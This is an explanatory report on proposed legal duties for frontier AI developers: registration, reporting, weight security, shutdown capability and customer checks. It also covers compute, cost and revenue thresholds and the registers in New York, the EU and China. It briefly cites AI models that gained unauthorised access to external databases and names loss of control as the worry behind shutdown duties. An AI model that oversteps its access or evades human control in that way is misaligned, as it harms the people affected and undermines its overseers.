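# Proposed duties for frontier AI developers: registration, training reports, security, shutdown capability and customer checks

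## The duties proposed for frontier AI developers and how they arose

Since 2023, lawmakers and researchers, most of them in the United States, have proposed legal duties for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Five duties recur: registering with an authority, reporting on what they train and release, securing their models against theft, keeping the ability to shut them down, and checking who their customers are. As of December 2026, some of these duties are law in California and the European Union. New York and Illinois have adopted laws that take effect at the start of 2027. The US Congress is considering several bills but has enacted none.

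### What a frontier model is, and where a duty can attach

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company or other body that trains one. More specific definitions vary. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with 24 authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks, defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon or by evading human control. The definition covers possible risks because many precautions have to be in place before anyone knows what a model can do. The paper acknowledges that this definition is too imprecise for a regulation. Legislators have mostly used a proxy instead, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic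 operations (FLOP) used to make the model. California and New York both set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and place heavier duties on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

Training usually starts by having the model predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text and computer code. Thousands of specialised chips run the text through the model, compare each prediction with the actual next token, and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make later predictions slightly better. After enough repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on narrower material, for example to teach it to follow instructions but refuse some requests.

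A model's weights are stored in a file. A trillion weights, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive from an electronics shop. Producing the weights of the leading models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, according to Anderljung and colleagues, and the cost has risen since. Running a model to produce outputs, known as inference, is vastly cheaper, so far more people can afford to misuse a dangerous model than to make one. But the largest models seldom run on consumer machines, so someone without a data centre would normally have to rent hardware from a compute provider, usually a cloud company.

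Many developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access through a chatbot or an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. These developers can monitor how the model is used, refuse customers or shut off the service. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download the open-weight model, retrain it and run it without the developer's knowledge. The developer cannot recall the copies.

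A legislature can attach duties at several points in this life cycle. When a developer rents chips, the law can require the compute provider to ask who is renting them. When training starts, it can require the developer to register or file a report. Weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, so a security duty that began at release would come too late. Staff also use models internally before release, and Anderljung and colleagues argue that a model can have a significant impact at that stage. A model's abilities keep changing after release, as users find better prompts and developers connect it to search engines and other tools, so a risk assessment from launch day becomes outdated. Open-weight release rules out many of these duties from then on, because there is no complete customer list to check and no central server to switch off. The developer therefore has to meet most of the legislature's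 requirements before releasing the weights.

### The five duties

1. Registration gives an authority a record of who the frontier developers are, and sometimes of their models. Without it a government may not know who is building what, or whom to telephone when something goes wrong. It differs from licensing, under which a developer needs the authority's approval before it trains or releases a model.
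2. Reporting adds what the developer is training and deploying, what its safety tests found and what has gone wrong. It addresses the same ignorance, which is deepest before release, when outsiders see almost nothing.
3. Security of the weights is the answer to theft. A thief who copies the file gets the model without paying for the training, and can run it outside the developer's monitoring.
4. Shutdown capability is the technical and organisational ability to stop a model's training, operation or use. The worry here is loss of control, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions and that nobody can halt in time.
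5. Customer verification, or know-your-customer (KYC), a term from banking, obliges a company to establish who its customers are and sometimes what they want the service for. It is a response to misuse by strangers. One version covers compute providers and another covers developers that sell access to their models.

The duties depend on one another. A developer can shut down only the copies of a model that it controls and can check only its own customers, so both duties lose much of their value if the model is stolen. An authority that receives no reports will also struggle to tell whether a developer has met the other duties.

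### The proposals of 2023

Licensing dominated the early debate. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval regulation for AI, collects some of the Senate testimony. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, supported risk assessments before deployment and the kind of licensing common in safety-critical industries. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, told senators that "we need a licensing regime".

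The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues followed in July 2023 and supplied much of the argument for these duties. Most AI rules at the time covered particular settings, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues argued that this approach would miss some of the gravest risks from general-purpose models, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly during training or after release, users keep finding ways around safeguards, and models spread quickly to people regulators cannot reach.

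Their evidence was most concrete on the last point. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. In March, a Stanford group spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT by fine-tuning LLaMA on an OpenAI model's outputs, a technique called distillation. They acknowledged in a footnote that the copy did not match the original. They had less evidence of danger. The models then in use did not yet appear to have the dangerous capabilities, and the case rested on what the next generation might do.

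Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to develop safety standards, monitor frontier development through registration and reporting, and enforce compliance. They treated a licence as the strictest option, suitable only for the highest-risk activities and only where other approaches looked inadequate. They also warned that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology. A licence to develop a model, rather than to release it, could depend on adequate protection against theft. Regulating at the development stage has precedents in the United States, which already requires a special certificate for testing experimental aircraft and registration for most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens.

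In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, went further. Their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), as copied in AGORA, would have made developers of sophisticated general-purpose models register with an independent oversight body. It would have tied licences to risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting. It also covered facial recognition and other high-risk uses, but did not address securing weights, shutting models down or verifying customers. Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of that year, according to his office's transcript, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. In September 2025 the two senators proposed a bill that would make developers join a federal evaluation programme before their advanced models enter interstate or foreign commerce, as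 Nextgov reported in *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

The executive branch moved faster. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to tell the federal government about their training runs, the security of their weights and the results of their safety tests. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies. The department published draft rules on reporting and customer checks in 2024 but had not finalized either when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The reporting duty ended with the order because Congress had never put it into law.

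### California's veto and the laws that followed

By then California had tried to legislate for four of the five duties, all except a register of developers, in a single bill, SB 1047, which both houses of its legislature passed in 2024. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) describes the final text. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to guard against unauthorised access, keep the ability to carry out a full shutdown, report safety incidents and hire an outside auditor every year. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to verify customers.

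Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the law should regulate harmful uses rather than the development process. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, thought the science was too immature and the risks were hypothetical. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected to the shutdown duty because she thought few people would build on an open model that someone else could shut down. An amendment met part of Li's objection by limiting key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", which meant that a shutdown would not reach downloaded copies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, supported the bill, calling it "a bare minimum for effective regulation". The developer Anthropic gave measured support, expecting a potential for serious misuse within perhaps one to three years.

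Lofgren's objection is now out of date, at least on cyber risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, cites models that have since found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and so might give the public a false sense of security. Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* examines it alongside the law that Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed on 19 December 2025. Both laws require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a document on how they assess and limit severe risks, and to report critical safety incidents,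 such as a loss of control that injures someone. New York's law also requires them to register. Both laws drop SB 1047's requirements for a full shutdown capability and for checks on customers who rent computing power. They keep security as a set of practices that developers must describe in their frameworks.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes these laws as part of a wider shift from open discussion of licensing in 2023 to an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues defend this approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology moves too fast for detailed rules. Under it, companies design and disclose their own precautions, and public bodies check their claims. The approach therefore depends heavily on how specific each developer chooses to be.

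California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster called it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The European Union extended its AI Act to general-purpose models, and those duties have applied since August 2025.

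### Washington in 2026

The Trump administration at first engaged with frontier safety mainly by trying to override state laws with federal law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in approach to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. In June an executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

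OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed an accord on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In December the six agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, though Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. These pledges are voluntary, but companies may be under more pressure than that suggests, since Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

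Two bills in Congress concern emergency shutdown. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. In September the Senate blocked Senator John Kennedy's attempt to fast-track a separate AI Emergency Button Act, as The Express Tribune reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill that week.

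Even people who want federal rules disagree about pre-empting state laws. The draft Great American AI Act would displace state laws on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock judged it the best federal framework so far, but worse than nothing as written because of that clause. The original FRONTIER Act of July was meant to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, none of the three leading bills (a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act) would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues.

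The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

| Instrument | Main content | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Reporting, security | In force; duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
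| New York RAISE Act | As California, plus registration | Adopted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety frameworks, independent audits | Adopted; takes effect at the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |
| US executive order of October 2023 | Reporting, customer checks | Lapsed; revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Security, shutdown, audits, customer checks | Vetoed September 2024 |
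| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | Registration and licensing | Lapsed; outline only, never enacted |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Federal evaluation before commercial use | Pending |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown capability | Pending in the House |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Emergency shutdown | Pending; Senate blocked fast-tracking |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluation by independent bodies | Pending in the House |
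| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Pending in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Pending; discussion draft |
| Great American AI Act | Federal framework with pre-emption | Pending; draft |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Government review before release | In force; voluntary for companies |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Internal controls, external auditors | Voluntary; first deadlines 31 December 2026 |

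## Deciding which developers and models are covered

Legislators must define which companies owe each of the five duties, and Ziosi and colleagues put this choice first among the decisions California faces in implementing SB 53. A threshold that is too low imposes paperwork on firms with harmless models, and one that is too high or measures the wrong thing leaves dangerous models exempt from all five duties. Legislators usually combine some of five tests: the computation used in training, the cost of that computation, the developer's revenue, what the model can do, and a regulator's decision to designate it.

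| Law or bill | Test for the model | Test for the developer | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation | None | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Legislature |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Computing power worth over $100 million | At least $500 million in revenue from the technology; offers access to third parties | Secretary of Homeland Security |

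### Training compute

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets its line at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies afterwards. A developer can forecast the total before it starts, with a standard approximation:

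training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are roughly the model's weights. For each token of training text, the model performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight. Many large models use only part of the network for any given token, so the formula counts only the active parameters.

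For example, a model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters and 3 × 10^13 training tokens needs 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP for its initial training, 10% below New York's threshold. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. This adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP and brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The law then applies only because it has a clause on later training. That clause would have mattered less in 2024, when Howard's *What policy makers need to know about AI* put the initial stage at more than 99% of the computation, compared with 82% in this example.

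The big advantage of a compute test over the others is that it can be applied before the model exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute, and that data centre operators may be able to check the figure. The report advises against using compute alone. Models for different kinds of data need very different amounts, better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed, and compute doesn't indicate how widely people will use the model.

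Developers can also easily stay just below the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that the thresholds create a regulatory cliff and an incentive to stay below them. The developer in the example could cut its training text by 13%, to 2.6 × 10^13 tokens, and finish at 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, probably with a small loss of ability.

Developers could also avoid coverage through their bookkeeping. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that companies may not track the exact compute behind a model, and that they could attribute it to several models or call part of it wasted. Outsiders can seldom contradict them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, the two numbers used in the formula for estimating compute.

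New York's list does not mention the small trial runs that companies use to find better training recipes. Companies spend heavily on these experiments, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes, and a better recipe makes the final run cheaper. A drafter who wants to include trial runs has to say so and specify which ones belong to which model.

### Cost and revenue

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $139 million if chips rent for $2 an hour. This estimate assumes chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second but run at 40% utilisation, because they spend part of the time waiting for data and for one another. Each chip then delivers 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so the run takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need about 29 days.

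That is close enough to $100 million to make a cost test look like another way of writing the compute test. The two come apart as soon as prices or chips change:

| Chip speed at full use (FLOP per second) | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | FLOP that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | $4 | $278 million | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 10^15 | $2 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^15 | $1 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
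| 2 × 10^15 | $2 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |

The last row requires no new hardware. *My picture of the present in AI* gives Nvidia's H100 chip about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice the speed in the worked example, and estimates that leading developers now mostly train at that precision. New York's definition counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can halve the cost of a run without changing its FLOP count.

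Whether this drift is a fault depends on what the test is for. A cost test continues to exempt a small firm with a fixed budget, even as that budget buys more computing. But if $100 million buys a more dangerous model each year, that model also stays exempt. A compute test has the opposite problem, since it covers smaller and smaller firms as computing gets cheaper.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers an AI system "developed utilizing a quantity of computing power" that would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing US market price of cloud computing, as determined by the Secretary of Homeland Security. Using the market price is sensible because a developer that owns its chips cannot avoid coverage by reporting a low internal cost. "Developed" also seems broader than "trained" and might include the experiments. But the bill does not specify which date's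 price applies. At $2 a chip-hour, the computing for the example model would cost $153 million, so the bill would cover it. If the price later halves and the Secretary uses the new one, the same computing would cost $76 million and the model would no longer be covered, though it is as capable as before.

Revenue tests are meant to protect small companies and use figures that firms already keep, but revenue has little to do with danger. The California report describes generic developer-level thresholds as undesirable in general, yet both state laws use one for their heavier duties. New York counts gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, including that of affiliates, which makes it harder to avoid the heavier duties by putting the model in a subsidiary with no income. A start-up with billions from investors and no sales still escapes those duties, whatever it has trained. If it meets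 the compute test, it owes only the law's basic duties, such as reporting safety incidents.

The Kill Switch Act has no lower tier, and its revenue test is narrower. The entity must have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the preceding calendar year. Suppose a company releases a new model in February 2027 and earns $3 billion from it by December. If "such technology" means that model, the company had no qualifying revenue in 2026, so the bill would not require it to be able to shut the model down until January 2028. By then it may have replaced the model, and the delay would start again. If the words mean all the company's systems above the cost line, an established developer could qualify on revenue from its older models, and only a newcomer would be exempt. The text supports either reading. New York avoids this ambiguity by counting total revenue, including that of affiliates.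 To cover newcomers as well, a drafter could multiply the latest quarter's revenue by four.

### Capability and designation

Legislators worry about what a model can do, so it seems natural to test that directly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already do so in their safety frameworks, each of which sets capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and controls on release, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes.

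A capability test cannot be run until a model exists, so it comes too late for any duty that should start with training. The result also depends on who does the testing and how hard they try, and a developer that wants to avoid being covered has a reason to test less thoroughly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours compute thresholds, adds that tests for known dangers miss unknown ones.

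A relative definition removes the need to set a fixed capability threshold in advance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a model or system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks, so the threshold rises as the field advances. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* placed GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. Judged on that ability alone, it would count as frontier, and no one would need to know its training compute.

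But a relative test stops covering older models once better ones appear, even if the older models can still help an attacker. It could also miss a specialised model that is excellent at finding software flaws but mediocre at everything else.

Designation lets a regulator cover a specific model or developer that falls below the numerical thresholds. EU law allows this for smaller models that pose a systemic risk, according to CSIS, and the Commission can also update the compute threshold without a new act of parliament. The Kill Switch Act goes further by requiring the Secretary to update the definitions of a covered entity and a covered technology by rule every year. The Secretary would have to weigh the burden on small businesses, national security, the models' capabilities and how developers make the weights available. That power could close the revenue gap, but a Secretary who disliked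 the law could presumably also use it to narrow coverage almost to nothing.

California chose to give officials less discretion. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust coverage, but amendments replaced that power with yearly recommendations to the legislature, according to the California State Assembly. A more basic limit of designation is that a regulator can only designate a model it has heard of, so it works better as a supplement to a numerical test than as a replacement.

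### How well compute thresholds work

The research group Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 publicly known models at or above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that Epoch thought were probably below it but could not rule out. Only two have an estimate above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Several others have no estimate.

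The numbers must be much higher now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario, 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It counted a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one, so a law that treats versions separately would cover more. *My picture of the present in AI* informally estimates, from the size of data centres, that Anthropic's Mythos is at around 10^27 FLOP. If that is roughly right, the best models of 2026 are at about ten times the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

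*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the 10^26 threshold imposes only a light burden, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. This holds only while the threshold is close to the size of the largest runs. Epoch's median forecast is that the largest runs will grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest run would be a tenth the size of the largest run about 18 months later. Legislators would then have to raise the threshold or cover more companies.

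Epoch tested how closely training compute tracks capability by estimating models' compute from their benchmark scores alone and comparing the estimates with the known figures. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Compute and capability are therefore related, but loosely, and the relation may be looser still for models that do extra reasoning before they answer, which the test left out. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP and scored like a model with 4.6 times as much. Another, Qwen-2.5 72B, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its scores implied 1.5 × 10^25, so a regulator working from benchmarks would have wrongly placed it above the EU's threshold. Transformer notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

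Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler allow for this looseness in the best-known defence of compute thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute should serve as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that capability tests should then determine what precautions the developer must take. On this view, the threshold can be an imprecise measure of risk as long as it can be applied early and with little effort, and catches most of the models that need scrutiny.

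Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the debate over using compute thresholds to decide which models are covered. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues that the relation between compute and risk is unstable and that thresholds don't account for what happens when people use a model. Pistillo and Villalobos list four ways to build a frontier-level model below the threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, expand an existing model, or use more compute at inference. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites initial training compute as an example of a proxy that went wrong. Ansari still concludes that thresholds are useful, but only for a first screening, which is close to Heim and Koessler's original position.

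How many dangerous models a compute threshold misses is still disputed, and that ought to affect where legislators set it. Wrongly including a harmless model burdens its developer little if the only duties are to register and answer some questions, whereas a dangerous model below the threshold never gets a closer look. That favours a low compute threshold for light duties, with capability tests determining who owes the heavier ones. The two state laws instead set a high compute threshold and use revenue to determine who owes the heavier duties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests keeping the compute threshold accurate by running capability tests on models near it and moving it when the results change.

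### Hard cases

Distillation can produce a capable model with training compute well below the thresholds. A student model with 7 × 10^10 parameters, trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, needs 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold. The student's capability depends on the training of the larger model it learned from, which New York's definition does not mention. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million in computing, but the amended law dropped that clause. Such a clause works when a developer distils its own model. It is harder to apply when an outsider distils the model through the API, because the regulator would have to prove where the training data came from.

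When outsiders fine-tune a model, it is unclear whether they or the original developer should be responsible for the result. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Howard describes a version of the Chinese open-weight model Qwen 2 that outside developers fine-tuned for about 0.03% of the original training time. It contradicted the Chinese government's positions on Taiwan and Xinjiang, which the original model had repeated. SB 1047's sponsor had proposed to release the original developer from liability only if someone else's fine-tuning exceeded 25% of the initial computation. Under that rule, Qwen's developer would have been liable for behaviour it had trained the model to avoid. Howard would regulate deployed systems instead of models, which puts the duty on whoever runs the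 altered version. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model using more than a third of its original compute legally becomes its provider. However, fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities that a model already has. Large gains in ability have usually needed about ten times more training, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, and few outsiders can pay for that.

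Under New York's wording, two unconnected companies could together use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model without either counting as a frontier developer. This could happen if company A uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train an open-weight model, and company B downloads it and adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP, and neither company meets that test alone. A court might still decide that B's total includes A's original training run, because the definition of a frontier model mentions that run. Companies that deliberately split the work are less likely to avoid the law, because "person" includes a group acting in concert.

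No threshold counts inference, the computation a model uses after training. Ansari found that the EU's rules, the revoked US order and the British guidance don't mention it. A model can reach better answers by reasoning for longer, or by making many attempts and picking the best. Ansari suggests an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that does this. The numbers are only illustrative, but more inference can clearly make up for less training. Adding inference to the legal total would be awkward, because the amount depends on the customer and changes from one request to the next. A developer could more easily test the model with plenty of inference and report what it can do.

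The California and New York laws both cover models that developers use only internally. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes the key words, "trained or initiated the training", which do not mention release. New York's law also covers a developer that has started training and intends to pass the threshold. The Kill Switch Act excludes internal models because it covers only entities that make the technology available to third parties. That seems a mistake in a bill about loss of control, because a shutdown duty would add the most before release, when the fewest other safeguards apply.

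The compute test applies to open-weight developers in the same way as to other developers. The Kill Switch Act is less clear, because it covers companies that offer a system through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and posting weights for download may not count. A cloud company that hosts the same model for paying customers could still be covered, because the bill applies to operators as well as developers.

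New York's law covers foreign developers whose models are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. On paper, that includes the developer of a Chinese open-weight model running on a server in Albany. The compute threshold matters more here than the wording. Epoch's list has Chinese, French and Saudi models above 10^25 FLOP, but the only two models with estimates above 10^26 are American.

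Few universities could spend $139 million on one training run, so they rarely approach any of these thresholds. New York exempts its own accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state. A university elsewhere gets no exemption if its model operates in New York. The Kill Switch Act exempts any entity that operates or offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, so a campus laboratory would lose the exemption once it sold access.

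## Registering developers and models

The first duty of a developer covered by a law is usually to identify itself to the government. The required filing depends on whether the law registers companies, registers models or requires a licence. Debates about "registration" often confuse these three approaches.

| | Registering a developer | Registering a model | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer files | Its identity, owners and contacts | The model's size, training compute, test results and release status | Evidence that it or its model meets a standard |
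| When | Before it starts the covered activity, then at intervals | At the start of training or before release, with updates | Before training or release, early enough for a decision |
| With whom | An office that keeps records | The same, with some technical staff | An authority that can refuse |
| Who may read it | Mostly the public | The public sees a summary, officials see the rest | The public sees the decision, officials see the evidence |
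| If it files nothing | A fine | A fine, and perhaps lost customers | The activity is illegal and the authority can stop it |

A register requires a developer only to submit a complete filing, so an official who finds the contents alarming has to act under some other law. A licensing system also lets the official refuse, and the developer has to wait for the decision.

### New York registers developers

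The New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the RAISE Act, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. It applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed the final wording on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

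The statement goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The registration portal opened on 10 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026), which gives developers about seven weeks to register.

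A developer registers on a short form, giving its legal and trading names, its main address, the address of each office in New York, and three contacts who can answer officials' questions. A private company also lists every owner who holds 5% or more, or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded company lists only those who hold 50% or more. An investor with 12% would therefore no longer be listed once the company went public, although federal securities rules normally make such a holding public.

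The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands. It also pays a "pro rata" share of the office's costs, but the statute doesn't specify the basis for dividing them. Suppose the office costs $6 million a year and has two registrants, with revenues of $600 million and $59.4 billion. Each would pay $3 million if the costs were split equally, but the smaller company would pay $60,000 if they were split by revenue.

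The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. It isn't clear who else can see the ownership information. The New York State Legislature expressly exempted incident reports and assessments of internal use from the state's freedom of information law, but not disclosure statements. A journalist could presumably request one, and the office would have to rely on the law's general exemptions to withhold any of it.

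After a hearing, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement, plus any unpaid fees. A full year without filing would cost $365,000 in penalties, or 0.07% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million line. The attorney general can also sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Wiley reads that power as covering a missing disclosure statement. These are small sums for a company that can spend $139 million on one training run. The RAISE Act doesn't expressly let anyone switch off an unregistered developer's model.

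The form doesn't describe individual models, so the office will learn from it that a company trains frontier models, but not how many it has or how large they are. The developer must renew its statement when ownership of "the frontier model" changes, even though the statement need not identify any model. The office could require these details, because the statute lets it decide what else the statement must contain. Smaller frontier developers don't register, so the office may first hear of one when the developer reports a critical safety incident.

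### The EU requires notice of each large model

The EU's duty applies to individual models. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or after "it becomes known" that it will.

The second condition can make the deadline much earlier. A cluster that needs 29 days to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP passes the EU threshold on the third day. But the developer knows the planned total before the run starts, and the Act's preamble notes that developers allocate their computing in advance. If a company commits to a run on 1 March and starts it on 1 April, the notification is arguably due by 15 March.

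The provider sends the information that shows the model meets the threshold. It may also argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its classification and the provider must meet the Act's heavier duties. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if nobody has notified it of the model, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. It must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

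A provider that notifies the Commission does not need its permission to keep training while officials read the file. The Commission can restrict or recall a model, but under a different article and for different reasons. The EU also keeps a separate register of "high-risk" systems, sorted by uses such as policing and education. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes that register as primarily a contact directory.

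### China files services

China's system grew out of its 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms. Within ten working days of launch, a provider whose algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file its name, the field of application and a self-assessment with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The regulator publishes a list of filed algorithms, and the provider displays its filing number to users. McKernon and colleagues think the system is mainly meant to manage generative AI's effect on public opinion and prevent social disruption.

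On paper this is a register, and the provider files after launch. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI added a security assessment for public services of this kind, and in practice the regulator has expected consumer chatbots to pass its review before launch, which makes the requirement a licence in effect. The measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could train the country's most capable model and use it internally without filing anything under them.

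### What a register of models would hold

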